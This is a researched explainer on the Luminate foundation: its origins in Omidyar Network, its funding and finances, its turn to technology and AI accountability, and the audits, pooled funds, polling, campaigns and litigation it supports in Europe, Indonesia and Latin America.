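# Luminate: the Omidyar foundation for digital rights and AI accountability

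## What Luminate is and how its aims narrowed to technology

Luminate is a philanthropic foundation that Pam Omidyar and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up in 2018. It makes grants to campaign groups, news organisations, researchers and lawyers, and runs some of its own campaigns and court cases. At first it funded a range of democratic causes, including open government and investigative journalism. It now concentrates on the harms and power of technology companies, including those that build AI.

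Luminate belongs to The Omidyar Group, a set of separate organisations through which the Omidyars give and invest. Two other parts of the group are easy to confuse with it. Omidyar Network, which the couple founded in 2004, housed Luminate's work until 2018 and still makes its own AI grants. The AI Collaborative, an initiative of the group, sometimes funds the same projects as Luminate.

Most of the money comes from the founders. According to Luminate Foundation's *Financial Statements* for 2018 and 2019, The Pierre M. Omidyar Trust gave the US foundation shares worth $50.9 million in 2018 and $7.2 million in 2019, each time for the following year's work. This pattern suggests that Luminate depends on its next gift, whereas an endowed foundation can live off its investments for decades. Luminate has also taken some outside money. Cause IQ, a database of American non-profits, lists $5 million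 from the Sandler Foundation for "Reset", the policy arm of Luminate's work on digital threats to democracy.

### Why it left Omidyar Network

Stephen King, Luminate's founding chief executive, described the split in a 2019 interview with the philanthropy magazine Alliance. The work began inside Omidyar Network about ten years earlier, mainly in the United States, as a government transparency programme based on the idea that people should be able to see how government works and hold it to account. Around 2010 and 2011, the years of the Arab Spring and the Open Government Partnership, whose member governments promise to be more open, it widened into the Governance & Citizen Engagement programme, on the belief that technology would be a liberalising force. By 2019 King thought this belief sounded "quite outmoded". The Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016, along with the rise of authoritarian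 and populist politics, had weakened it.

That reversal was one of King's two main reasons for the separation. The board, which included Pierre Omidyar, concluded that groups resisting the loss of freedoms needed an organisation devoted to supporting them. The other reason was that Omidyar Network had offered fairly standard grants and investments, while the recipients were asking for help with management, campaigning and advocacy. King also wanted Luminate to have a more assertive voice. Stacy Donohue, then a managing director, said much the same in Government Technology's *New Global Civic Tech Group Emerges from Omidyar Network*, stressing agility and the freedom to take stronger stands. Both were insiders presenting a new organisation, and neither explained what had kept the programme from speaking up before.

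The new structure had what Alliance and King called a "dual chequebook". A tax-exempt 501(c)(3) charity made the grants, and a limited liability company (LLC) could invest in businesses for profit. King said equity investments made up about 15 per cent of the portfolio. They went to independent media and to civic technology, meaning software that links residents with their local government. For example, SeeClickFix sold American local governments a system that let people report services that had stopped working, and Colab.re ran a similar channel for Brazilian cities.

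Unlike a US private foundation, an LLC does not have to publish its giving, which is awkward for a funder of financial transparency. When the interviewer raised this, King replied that Luminate reported each grant under the International Aid Transparency Initiative, a common standard for publishing aid data, and would soon open a searchable database of all its grants and investments.

### Four causes, then two themes

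Luminate started with four programmes, and King described the balance between them as reasonably even.

- **Civic empowerment** helped people put pressure on officials. Residents of Rio de Janeiro used the organising tools of Nossas, a Brazilian group, to stop the closure of a community school.
- **Financial transparency** supported investigations into corruption, such as the six-year inquiry by the campaign group Global Witness into a Nigerian oil concession.
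- **Independent media** paid for journalism, including the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which published the Panama Papers.
- **Data and digital rights** funded groups such as Privacy International, which challenges state surveillance.

Data rights are people's legal claims over how others collect and use information about them. In the European Union they rest mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Such rights are of little use if each person has to enforce them alone. Luminate argued in *Data and digital rights* that institutions such as regulators, consumer groups and civil society should carry more of the burden, and this view explains much about whom it chose to fund.

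King would not rank the four programmes but expected data rights and independent media to become more prominent in 2019. The murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi had drawn attention to press freedom, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the political use of Facebook users' data, had done the same for privacy.

Luminate began rewriting its strategy in June 2021 and finished in 2022. Its *Strategic Plan 2022-2027* replaced the four programmes with two themes, each with two outcomes for tracking progress. Under "Participation & Dissent", Luminate wanted underrepresented groups to have more influence over the issues that affect them, and people to be able to organise and challenge power safely and effectively. Under "Information Ecosystems", it wanted the information that shapes people's views to become more accurate, independent and inclusive, and public debate to become better informed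 and less divisive.

Civic empowerment fits easily under the first theme and independent media under the second. Financial transparency has no obvious successor, since none of the four outcomes concerns public money or corruption, though investigative journalism could still cover both. Luminate's description of how it works no longer mentioned for-profit investment. It listed funding existing groups, helping others with new ideas, seeding organisations where none existed, and running its own projects. The terms of the grants may have tightened as well. King had told Alliance that Luminate gave unrestricted grants wherever possible, so that recipients could spend the money on salaries or office costs without asking. Under the 2022 plan, existing groups would receive "restricted and programmatic funding", along with coaching, advice, wellness stipends and events for learning from one another.

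Technology lost its own programme, although Luminate later narrowed its aims to technology. It became "a digital lens" on both themes, something that could help people take part in politics but that governments could also use to watch and silence them.

Under the plan, regional teams set many of their own priorities in nine countries: Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa; Malaysia and Indonesia; and Mexico, Colombia, Argentina and Brazil. Teams in all three regions had goals for fairer representation, the protection of activists and better information. In *Our new strategy*, King gave varied examples, including a digital news outlet in Colombia, help for Kenyans who needed identity documents, and work against disinformation in Indonesia. A Global Programmes team worked across the regions.

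A fifth team, Luminate Strategic Initiatives, addressed digital threats to democracy through policy, campaigns, litigation and partnerships with other funders. The plan assigned it to Europe and the United States, but Luminate describes the team as working primarily in Europe because, it says, European rules to constrain Big Tech are the strongest in the world. Those rules include the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law that sets duties for online platforms, with the strictest duties for the largest ones.

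### The turn to technology companies

The plan was meant to last until 2027, but Luminate changed course before then. It announced on its news page, *Notícias e blog*, that by 2026 "all our work" would challenge the harms and "outsized power" of Big Tech, social platforms and AI companies, especially where marginalised people are hurt most. On a plain reading, this rules out grants that have little to do with technology, such as the one for Kenyan identity papers, which a digital lens leaves room for.

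The change probably came from a strategy review by Melanie Hui, now the chief executive. Council on Foundations' *Melanie Hui* describes the review as her last task before she took that job. Luminate announced her appointment under a headline saying she would lead its "work on tech accountability".

AI accountability, a large part of that work, means making those who build or use AI systems answer for harm, through audits, disclosure, regulators and courts. The main European law for this is the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The regional teams' output has moved in the same direction. Luminate has published polling by the research company Ipsos in which 55 per cent of people across Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico supported regulating AI. It has also published an Ipsos study on how AI-made content can sway opinion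 in Indonesia.

Media Defence, a charity that helps journalists in court, sums up Luminate's current strategy as digital rights, fair digital markets and a stronger information ecosystem. Digital rights return from the 2018 list, and the information ecosystem is carried over from the 2022 plan. Fair digital markets, which raise the economic question of whether a handful of companies have grown too dominant, had no heading in either plan. The summary leaves out participation and dissent, which made up half of the 2022 plan. In 2025 *Luminate*, The Omidyar Group's own entry for the foundation, still gave the 2022 mission, which does not mention technology.

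It is harder to tell which groups lost funding as a result. Luminate's *Alumni* shows how wide the old portfolio was, listing more than 170 former partners, as Luminate calls the organisations it funds. Many belong to the older causes, such as Transparency International, the Open Data Charter, the International Budget Partnership, Tax Justice Network Africa and SeeClickFix. The list also includes press-freedom groups, among them Reporters Without Borders and the Committee to Protect Journalists. But Foxglove, the Open Rights Group and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties are there too, and they all work on subjects that Luminate has kept. The list gives no dates or reasons. Some of the grants date from the Omidyar Network years, and some may have ended simply because their term was up.

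### Who runs it

King led Luminate from its founding until the end of 2024. Hui took over on 1 January 2025, after five years at the foundation, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects. Hui had run the Asia programme and has a background more in development than in technology policy. Earlier jobs, listed in Skoll Foundation's *Melanie Hui*, included communications at the World Bank, grant strategy at the Chandler Foundation and work on a community-led clean water franchise in rural Bangladesh.

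Under King, the heads of the regional and global teams sat on a leadership team. Luminate named the team's members when Juana Kweitel, a former director of the Brazilian human rights group Conectas, joined to run Global Programmes. They included Hui and Martin Tisné, the head of Luminate Strategic Initiatives.

Luminate appointed an AI specialist, Tabitha Goldstaub, to its board while King was still in charge. Goldstaub was a former chair of the UK government's AI Council and a co-founder of the technology festival CogX. Her appointment came soon after those of Latanya Mapp Frett, Alessandra Orofino and Theo Sowa. In welcoming Goldstaub, King described generative AI mainly as a threat to public debate, a possible "turbo charger for hate and disinformation". The appointment suggests that Luminate was coming to AI through its older concern with platforms.

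Pierre Omidyar appears to play a small part in Luminate's daily running. Intellispect's *Luminate Foundation Inc*, which draws on US tax returns, lists him as chairman in about 2021, working an average of 0.09 hours (about five minutes) a week. The same list gives Patricia Christen's title as "Vice Chair & Chair", which may mean that the chair changed hands that year. Omidyar's hours are a poor measure of his influence, however, because his trust supplies the money.

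### How much it has given

Luminate and its staff have published several funding totals, which depend on the starting date used. In late 2018, Government Technology reported about $320 million for 240 groups over roughly the previous decade. A few months later, King put the total at $306 million for about 230 organisations over ten years. Both sums describe Omidyar Network's spending before the split. The Conversation's profile of Luminate gives a later total of $414 million for 348 organisations.

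That larger figure is almost certainly a running total that starts in the Omidyar Network years, not Luminate's own giving since 2018, even though the profile opens with that date. APC, a network of digital-rights groups, gives the same figure alongside the four programmes of 2018, so the text predates the 2022 plan. King expected to give about $60 million in 2019. At that pace, Luminate would have needed nearly seven years to reach $414 million from nothing, but less than two from $306 million.

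The US foundation's accounts are more reliable, but they show only $770,000 of grants by Luminate Foundation in 2019. Most of that year's $60 million presumably still passed through Omidyar Network Fund, the older organisation's charity. On 1 January 2020 Luminate Foundation took on $30.7 million of the fund's grants, along with investments worth $4.0 million.

In its 2022 tax return, Luminate reported $35.2 million in contributions and $34.3 million in grants paid. It also sold securities for $35.4 million, all but $0.7 million of which was gain, as one would expect of shares that a company's founder had held for a long time. The figures for the next two years come from Grantable's *Luminate Foundation Inc*, a summary of the foundation's tax filings. The amount given in 2023 is calculated from the 21.1 per cent fall that Grantable reports for 2024.

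| Year | Revenue | Given away | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $34.9m | $34.3m | $59.7m |
| 2023 | $2.0m | about $28.5m | $32.7m |
| 2024 | $0.9m | $22.5m | $11.0m |

The foundation received almost no new money after 2022 and paid its grants from what it already held. It made 91 grants in 2024, down from about 126 the year before, while the average grant rose by 9 per cent to $247,000. Fewer and larger grants would fit a narrower strategy, but having less money would also reduce the number. At the end of 2024 the foundation held less than half of what it had given away that year, so it would need another large gift to keep giving at that rate.

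The US foundation is only one of several Luminate companies, so none of this proves that the Omidyars have been withdrawing. The 2024 accounts of *Luminate Strategic Initiatives*, which has also been a registered British charity since January 2024, list five related bodies, including a holding LLC and a British company, Luminate Projects Limited, that can make grants. The charity is tiny. The only contribution it received in 2024 was $41,645 from Luminate Projects Limited, and its sister companies supply its staff and offices. Money that moves through those companies would not appear in the US foundation's returns, so the sums in the table are a minimum for what Luminate gives.

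## How Luminate funds data rights and AI accountability

Much privacy law gives each person control over "their" data by letting them agree or refuse when a company asks for it. Martin Tisné, who ran Luminate's data and digital rights programme, argued that this consent cannot protect people from systems that sort them into groups, and Luminate's grants in this field are based on that argument. If he is right, most of the protection has to come from regulators, researchers, lawyers and campaigners, and Luminate funds the last three.

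### Why consent is not enough

Tisné (2018) made an early version of the argument in *A bill of data rights is needed to protect freedom of expression*, which criticised the idea that people should own their data. Tisné pointed out that someone who refuses to share any data can still be harmed, because an organisation can draw conclusions about that person from other people's data. Tisné proposed a bill of rights covering how organisations use data, whoever owns it. It would forbid unreasonable surveillance, hidden manipulation of people's behaviour and unfair discrimination on the basis of data.

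Two years later, *The Data Delusion* (Tisné, 2020) shifted its focus from individuals to groups. Any one person's data is worth little to a technology company. In 2018 Facebook took in about $10 per daily user, yet it made $22 billion in profit. The value lies in patterns across millions of people, which a company can apply to anyone who resembles them. Tisné compared data to carbon dioxide because other people's emissions affect a household far more than its own do.

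The essay described three kinds of harm.

- **Individual harm** comes from data about the person who suffers it, as when an employer rejects an applicant because of their age. Existing law covers this fairly well.
- **Inferred harm** falls on people whose data nobody needed to collect. Researchers took public photographs from a dating site to build algorithms that guess a person's sexuality. The people at risk include strangers whom such an algorithm later labels, rightly or wrongly.
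- **Optimised harm** is a side effect of what a system aims for. Tisné's example was YouTube, whose recommendations led viewers towards more extreme videos because viewers were drawn to them. The damage can reach people who never use the site.

Tisné thought the GDPR was weak on inferred and optimised harm. Its rules on automated decisions apply only when a decision is fully automated, uses personal data and has a significant effect, and a claim must centre on a particular victim. The design professor David Carroll ran into this problem after using British data protection law to seek his own file from Cambridge Analytica. He hoped the file would help explain the company's effect on democracy. He also challenged the company's liquidation on public-interest grounds, but lost.

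As a remedy, Tisné proposed a "Public Interest Data Bill". Before using a high-risk algorithm, a company or government would have to publish an assessment of its effects on different groups and give the public a real say. The bill would also cover partly automated decisions and non-personal data, and let organisations as well as individuals demand information. Regulators would get more money and the power to punish. According to Tisné, half of Europe's data protection authorities had five or fewer technical experts.

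Scholars outside Luminate have reached similar conclusions. In *Privacy's Rights Trap*, Waldman (2022) argued that individual rights to see, correct or delete data do not address the social harms of the information economy and shift the burden of regulation onto individuals.

The remedy is more open to dispute. In *A new balance for data protection*, an essay on Luminate's site, Valente and Brito Cruz of the Brazilian centre InternetLab agreed that the harms are collective but worried about the phrase "public interest". When the state decides what that phrase means, officials gain discretion, which is risky where business interests have captured the government. Valente and Brito Cruz added that Brazil already has strong legal tools for collective claims over the environment and consumer protection, so countries may need different reforms. Tisné's bill would at least bind governments as well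 as companies, but the state would still have to enforce its safeguards, including against itself.

### Four ways of working

The 2022 plan describes four ways Luminate pursues its aims. The simplest is to support an existing group, such as Red en Defensa de los Derechos Digitales (R3D), a Mexican organisation that defends privacy and free expression online. Kindora, a database of foundations' grants, lists $650,000 for R3D's work against surveillance and the misuse of AI. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but the financial totals beside it match Luminate Foundation's 2024 tax return.

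The same list includes core funding for Paradigm Initiative, a digital-rights group in Lagos, and general operating grants to other organisations. The foundation therefore seems to have been more flexible than the plan's wording suggested.

A second approach is to develop a new idea with other people. Luminate's *Introducing a new data rights agency* describes how this produced AWO, a law firm and consultancy. Luminate began talking to AWO's future founders after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about two years before the firm's public launch. It paid a consultant to work out a business model, then gave a grant to get the firm started. AWO quietly built up a client list for six months before it opened to the public.

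Apart from AWO, the legal work that Luminate funds is mostly strategic litigation, in which campaigners choose cases because a win could change a rule or a practice. By contrast, people who think a company or public body has misused their data can go directly to AWO to find out whether they have a claim. The firm can also challenge government policy or sue over the misuse of many people's data at once. Luminate hoped that AWO would eventually support itself and that other firms would copy the model.

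The other half of AWO's business is consultancy. It advises charities, companies and governments, according to *Mathias Vermeulen*, a profile of its co-founder by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS). Fees from these clients could free AWO from relying on grants, but they could also limit whom it can sue, since a firm that advises a company on data protection will struggle to represent people with a claim against that company.

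Luminate also starts organisations when it thinks no suitable one exists. With BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, and others, it created the International Fund for Public Interest Media to raise money quickly for independent news in low- and middle-income countries. The fund belongs more to Luminate's older media work than to data rights, but Luminate used the same method of building an institution that other donors can pay into.

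Luminate also runs its own projects, including advocacy, campaigns and court cases about digital threats to democracy. In this work, its staff take public positions under Luminate's name, so it bears more of the political risk than it does as a funder.

Luminate also gives its partners non-financial help. It says its teams assess what each organisation needs and then find the support, which may be an outside consultant or a Luminate employee acting as an in-house adviser. This could be valuable to a small group that has good lawyers but nobody to manage its finances. It also brings the funder close to how the group is run, and a grantee may find its funder's advice hard to turn down. In its plan, Luminate acknowledges the imbalance and promises to consider "power dynamics carefully".

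### The AI Accountability Lab

Audits can show how an algorithm treats a group when no single user can see it. They test a system, or the data behind it, against a stated standard. Luminate funds such work at several places, including the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab opened on 28 November 2024, according to Trinity College Dublin's *The AI Accountability Lab* (2024). Abeba Birhane, who leads it, moved from cognitive science to auditing AI during a PhD, out of concern about biased and inaccurate training data.

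The lab audits training datasets and AI models already in use, especially models that affect vulnerable people. It also studies "corporate capture", companies' influence over the rules meant to constrain them. At the launch, Trinity College Dublin gave examples of the failures it had in mind. An algorithm that Britain's National Health Service used to allocate livers seemed to leave patients under 45 unable to get a transplant, however ill they were. Danish child protection services had adopted a decision tool without a formal evaluation, and its risk scores turned out to be inconsistent.

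The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. For one of the lab's 2026 studies, Dick Blankvoort, Harshvardhan Pandit and Maximilian Gahntz devised a framework for judging the quality of these summaries and posted an analysis of published ones. The title of their accompanying article accused big AI developers of "skirting" the requirement. The requirement achieves little if nobody checks the summaries, and few members of the public have the time or skill to do so.

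Another study, by Pandit, Blankvoort, Sasha Luccioni and Birhane, examined the terms of use of six generative AI services and what they mean for EU consumers' rights. The lab has also analysed computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds the lab, says this analysis revealed a close but hidden relationship between the visual recognition industry and growing surveillance of people.

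MacArthur calls that work "groundbreaking", but the foundation has an interest in the lab's success. The papers on training-data summaries and terms of use both appeared at the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a leading academic venue for such research, which is better evidence of their quality. The AI Accountability Lab has also put the data for both papers online, so critics can check them. This matters because the lab has strong views. It traces some of AI's problems to "oppressive capitalist structures" and wants to "challenge and dismantle harmful technologies".

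The lab started with just under €1.5 million from Luminate, the AI Collaborative and MacArthur. Trinity did not say how much each gave, but MacArthur reports $400,000 in support since 2024, or about €380,000 at the exchange rate of the time. If all of it was part of the original sum, the two Omidyar organisations provided roughly €1.1 million, about three-quarters of the total.

### The European AI & Society Fund

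Luminate also supports AI accountability work through a pooled fund, which collects money from several foundations and makes its own grants. This lets a foundation reach small organisations in many countries without finding and assessing each one itself. Grantees can get money from several foundations through one application.

Luminate gave $1 million to one such body, the European AI & Society Fund. In *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work*, the fund said it would use the money to support more organisations, build their skills and strengthen the voices of people whom AI is most likely to harm. Guillermo Beltrà, policy director of Luminate Strategic Initiatives, argued that Europe could take a different path on AI but would need well-funded experts in civil society to do so.

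The European AI & Society Fund gives some groups flexible, long-term funding and makes more targeted grants where it sees a particular opportunity. Its *Strategy 2026-2030* names climate, labour and the "social fabric" as areas the fund may explore for these grants. The fund also helps grantees work together and manage themselves, much as Luminate does for its partners.

Luminate created its €4 million "Making Regulation Work" programme after the EU passed the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which deals with the market power of the largest platforms. Campaigners who had spent years arguing over the text of these laws now had to use them. The programme funds social justice and digital-rights groups to test what the new rules can do, seek redress for people harmed by AI, and press for accountability where the rules have gaps.

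When Luminate made its grant, the fund aimed to bring at least €10 million more into the field by 2025. It later announced that 18 funding partners had pledged €10 million "to redirect AI". The 2026–2030 strategy uses similar wording, so the pledge is probably for that period and may not count towards the 2025 target. The strategy describes a collaboration of 17 foundations rather than 18, perhaps only because the fund counted them at a different time.

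### Two routes to the same lab

In June 2025 the Dublin lab won a grant from the same fund, "Making Regulation Work". ADAPT's *AI Accountability Lab Awarded €199,978 Grant to Advance Justice-Oriented AI Auditing* (2025) reports that the grant would pay for an audit framework combining computational methods, theories of justice and existing regulation. The fund chose 15 grantees from more than 300 proposals.

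Omidyar money can therefore reach the lab directly, from Luminate and the AI Collaborative, and indirectly, through the fund. A list of the lab's supporters would include four names, one of them MacArthur, but two belong to the same family's group and a third, the fund, receives some of that group's money. Luminate is only one of many contributors to the fund, however, and pooled money can't be traced to individual donors. Even if none of the €199,978 came from Luminate, the two Omidyar organisations would have supplied about two-thirds of the roughly €1.7 million in these two awards.

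That is financial dependence, which is different from control. There is no sign that the Omidyars or their staff have shaped the lab's findings, and its funders are publicly known. The lab also won the fund's grant in a tough competition, which suggests that it can win money on merit. The fund's independence from Luminate depends on how much say its contributors have in choosing grantees.

Funders are more likely to influence research earlier, when they decide whom to support. Luminate wants to curb the power of technology companies, and it backed a researcher who had already criticised them, so it would not need to interfere to get research that broadly fits its outlook. The practical danger for the lab is that the Omidyars might change course, as they have before, and leave a large gap in its budget.

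### Did Luminate's partners win Indonesia's data protection law?

In June 2024 King and Hui spoke to the Asia Philanthropy Circle, a network of donors, in Singapore. *Conversation with Luminate* (Khin 2024), the host's notes of the meeting, reports that Luminate was funding Indonesian organisations that worked with government partners on AI governance, and that this effort "has led to the passing of the data-protection bill". That is a strong causal claim, but the wording is Khin's, and the speakers may have been more careful.

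Work on Indonesia's data protection law began before Luminate existed. Privacy International's *The Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy (ELSAM)* notes that the communications ministry had been proposing such a law since 2014 and issued a first draft in 2015. Parliament passed the final version on 20 September 2022, during a scandal over leaked data that explains the timing better than a grant programme does. A hacker known as Bjorka had taken data from government-run apps, and someone had stolen 1.3 billion SIM card registration records. *What Can We Expect of Indonesia's PDP Law?* (Nugroho and Syarief, 2023) reports that observers saw the vote as a reaction to the leaks. Reuters' *Indonesia parliament passes long awaited data protection bill* (2022) also notes that the vote followed a series of breaches, one of which had exposed the president's vaccine records.

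Civil society took part in the long argument over the bill. Global Voices' *Activists strive for data protection in Indonesia* (2022), an article commissioned by the maker of a messaging app, attributes much of the delay to a dispute over who would enforce the law. The government wanted its own ministry to enforce it, while parliament and campaigners wanted an independent body. The law left the design of the authority to the president, so the campaigners failed to secure one of their main demands.

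Luminate's *Human Rights Day in the digital era* lists two of those groups, the Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy (ELSAM) and the Southeast Asia Freedom of Expression Network (SAFEnet), as partners. Before the vote on Indonesia's personal data protection law, SAFEnet and its allies objected that the draft provided for no independent enforcer, according to Coconuts' *Indonesia finally has a law on personal data protection*. In *Privacy law needed but critics warn of govt overreach*, Suhenda (2022) quoted ELSAM's Wahyudi Djafar warning that the new authority might favour the state and that vague criminal provisions could catch too many people.

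The law also bears out Valente and Brito Cruz's worry about the phrase "public interest". It makes an exception for the public interest "in the context of governance" but none for journalism. A coalition that included the Alliance of Independent Journalists complained that this wording served the state and could expose reporters to prosecution for publishing a politician's record. By 2025 SAFEnet was among the groups bringing a Constitutional Court challenge to the provisions on disclosing personal data (Asia Pacific Solidarity Network, 2025).

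Luminate's funding is harder to connect to the vote. Its list gives no dates or amounts for ELSAM or SAFEnet. Kindora records $550,000 for the Tifa Foundation in Jakarta and $327,184 for EngageMedia's work on Indonesian AI governance and surveillance, but dates both grants well after the law passed. ELSAM also had other supporters. Cybil Portal's *Mainstreaming Human Rights in Cyber Law Reform* describes a 2019 project in which the Cyber and Critical Tech Cooperation Program worked with ELSAM on Indonesia's cyber laws.

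The record shows only that groups which have at some point received Luminate funding argued for stronger data protection and criticised the law that emerged. Showing that Luminate helped bring the law about would require grants from before September 2022 and some evidence that the recipients changed the text or won votes for it.

Much of the protection has also been delayed. *PDP Law Updates* (2026), a briefing by the Indonesian law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, reports that the government enacted the main implementing regulation only on 16 July 2026 and gave organisations until 16 January 2027 to comply. In September 2026, four years after the vote, Indonesia had still not set up the authority meant to enforce the law.

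## How Luminate campaigns and litigates in Europe and the UK

European countries, unlike Indonesia, have long had a data protection law and authorities to enforce it, and the EU has since added laws on platforms and AI. This largely explains why Luminate, a foundation with American money, based its own advocacy there. It thinks European rules have the best chance of changing how platforms make money.

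European regulators can also act against the companies. Many of them run their European business from Dublin, which makes Ireland's data protection regulator unusually important. The DSA's strictest duties cover platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include the American giants. Luminate also had contacts to build on in the UK, Germany and France, the countries in its Western Europe portfolio, which it dates to 2017.

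The four strands of Luminate Strategic Initiatives' work cover different stages of a law. Policy staff give lawmakers research and technical advice while they write it. Campaigners then build public support for enforcing it, and litigators test it in court. Partnerships bring in other funders and the organisations that do much of the work. Luminate lists nine people on the team, three of them in litigation, so it could hardly do all this alone.

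Luminate seems to be phasing out the team's name, Luminate Strategic Initiatives. An earlier Luminate home page used the name, but a newer one instead lists a Europe programme with EU and UK teams. The British charity still has the old name. The newer page describes the European teams as funding work through "regulators, courts, and storytellers". That may mean more grants and less campaigning under Luminate's own name, though it could just be a shorter description.

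### Reset

Luminate did much of its early policy work through Reset, which it launched with the Sandler Foundation in 2020. Stanford CIS's *Former Clinton aide seeks to rewrite anti-tech lobbying rulebook*, a press extract about the launch, puts Reset's funding at up to $10 million a year. Ben Scott, who ran Reset, had worked for Hillary Clinton at the State Department and during the 2016 presidential campaign. According to Reset, the job grew out of his earlier post as Luminate's director of policy and advocacy.

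Reset wanted to give officials the kind of data and inside knowledge that technology companies usually keep to themselves. It lobbied for new rules and funded researchers and campaigners. Doing both can make a small field better organised, but lawmakers may then hear similar advice from Reset and several groups it funds, and mistake it for independent agreement.

Reset left Luminate on 1 January 2024 and became a separate organisation. In their joint announcement, King and Scott listed "supporting the passage" of the DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act among Reset's successes. The claim is modest and probably fair, but they named no clause that Reset had changed or vote it had won.

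King and Scott had also made attracting other funders an early test of Reset's success. They named five: Luminate, the Sandler Foundation, Omidyar Network, the Skoll Foundation and the Packard Foundation. Luminate and Omidyar Network belong to The Omidyar Group, and Jeff Skoll, eBay's first president, founded the Skoll Foundation, so although Reset had broadened its support, a good deal of it still came from people who had made their money at eBay.

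### Testing Meta with hate-speech adverts

Once a law is in place, campaigners need evidence that companies are breaking it. In 2023 Ekō, a campaign group that Luminate calls a partner, looked for such evidence by submitting AI-generated adverts containing extreme hate speech to Meta, which accepted them. Zee News' *Hate-Filled Communal Ads On Facebook By Fake Accounts Become Rampant* reports that the adverts promoted violence, racism and antisemitism. Ekō withdrew them before publication.

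The test works because Meta reviews adverts before they run. If a reviewer or an automated filter approves an advert that Meta's rules plainly forbid, the first check has failed. Withdrawing the advert protects the public, but nobody then learns whether a later check would have caught it.

Luminate's media briefing *Democracy, human rights and the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) promoted the result without giving the number of adverts submitted or accepted. This is a serious omission, because eight failures in ten attempts would mean something very different from eight in a thousand. Counts are available for similar tests in Norway, India and Germany. Global Witness ran the Norwegian test with SumOfUs, later renamed Ekō. The Indian figures come from Ekō's *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters*, and the German figures come from Heise's *Before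 the election*.

| Test | Platform | Adverts submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, October 2022 | Meta | 12 | 12 |
| India, May 2024 | Meta | 22 | 14 |
| Germany, February 2025 | Meta | 10 | 5 |
| Germany, February 2025 | X | 10 | 10 |

The falling share for Meta may not reflect progress, because the campaigners wrote different adverts for different countries each time. The German comparison between Meta and X is more useful because Ekō ran both tests in the same week.

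The European Commission can use such evidence to enforce the DSA. The law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections, and the Commission can investigate and fine those that fall short. A batch of bad adverts can give it a reason to examine how a platform's review system works, although a single one does not prove a breach, since no system catches everything. Ekō's 2025 findings went to the Commission, according to Ynetnews' *X and Meta approved antisemitic and anti-Muslim content in Germany*. Ekō's *New report*, from 2024, had already urged European leaders to use the law against Meta over far-right adverts. By then, the Commission had opened proceedings against the company under the DSA.

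Luminate's briefing linked the 2023 test to a breach of platforms' duties under the DSA. Ekō had published the results before those duties took effect, so they could show only how Meta reviewed adverts beforehand. Kowatek's *Meta, X approved ads containing violent anti-Muslim, antisemitic hate speech*, a copy of a TechCrunch article, compares the 2023 and 2025 tests and suggests that the law had made no difference to Meta. Ten adverts are too few to support that, but they do show that Meta's first check was still unreliable about 18 months after the law began to apply to it. Most of the adverts were probably illegal in Germany.

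### Polls as evidence and as advocacy

Luminate also commissions polls to show that the public wants tougher rules. In 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,008 people in France, 2,067 in Germany and 2,156 in Britain, according to Demostat, a Serbian research site. Among those with some understanding of AI and deepfakes, 70 per cent in Germany and the UK and 57 per cent in France worried that the technology could undermine elections.

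Luminate headlined the results "Europeans fear AI threat to elections", but many respondents did not understand the tools, so these percentages do not describe the whole population. The poll also asked about social media's effect on democracy. In the UK, 54 per cent thought it harmful and 10 per cent positive. The German figures were much closer, at 33 and 18 per cent.

The most one-sided answers were about personal data. In the UK, 88 per cent of respondents thought it important that social media companies let users exercise their right to object to the use of their data for targeting, compared with 81 per cent in France and 75 per cent in Germany. Few people will tell a pollster that one of their rights is unimportant, and a harder question would have been whether they would still object if they had to pay for the service.

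Luminate used the figures straight away. In *EU regulations will be put to the test*, its campaigns director, Alaphia Zoyab, told Hurst that the DSA would be "critical" to restraining the companies and that the coming elections were the law's first real test. The briefing cited the 88 per cent figure in arguing against a British data bill.

None of this measures whether AI changes elections. In *10 Questions about AI and elections*, Helming and Marsh found very little evidence that manipulated content, AI-made or otherwise, had pushed an election towards a different result. They work for AlgorithmWatch, a German group that is critical of technology companies, and Luminate had recommended another of the group's studies to reporters. Fear of manipulation can still be a reason to regulate, because people may stop trusting a fair result, but that is a different argument from the one in the headlines.

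Luminate later took the same approach outside Europe. For its Latin American poll, Ipsos questioned 4,003 people online in August and September 2024, and 55 per cent supported regulating AI. Luminate's *Conhecimento sobre IA aumenta percepção de riscos desta tecnologia* reports that support rose to 65 per cent among those who said they understood AI well. Respondents were also wary of AI in government, with 54 per cent opposing its use for decisions in court.

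The survey cannot establish the claim in the Portuguese title, that knowing about AI increases people's sense of its risks. Men, richer people and the better educated were more likely to say they understood AI, and their gender, income or education might explain their views. The same groups were also more comfortable using AI in their daily lives, which does not fit well with the simple idea that knowledge causes alarm.

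In Indonesia, Ipsos interviewed 1,000 adults aged 21 to 65 online for Luminate in late 2024. Luminate's *Indonesia faces unique threat from AI manipulation, research shows* reported that 75 per cent thought AI-made content could affect the public's political views, while 63 per cent thought it could affect their own. Luminate suggested that people who felt immune might be the easiest to manipulate, because 42 per cent of them lacked confidence in their ability to spot AI-made content. That 42 per cent amounted to about 14 per cent of the whole sample, and Ipsos did not test whether they could spot such content. Ipsos only collected the data, while Luminate designed the survey and interpreted the results.

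### Taking companies to court

The litigation team backs people who challenge unlawful uses of data and seek remedies for harm by large technology companies, according to IAPP's *Emmanuelle Debouverie*, a profile of the team's head. Litigation is attractive largely because of collective redress, a fairly new European procedure that lets an organisation claim compensation for many consumers at once. O'Regan (2025) explained in Politico that the procedure worries businesses because a million people might each claim €400. That would total €400 million, for a loss that hardly anyone would sue over alone.

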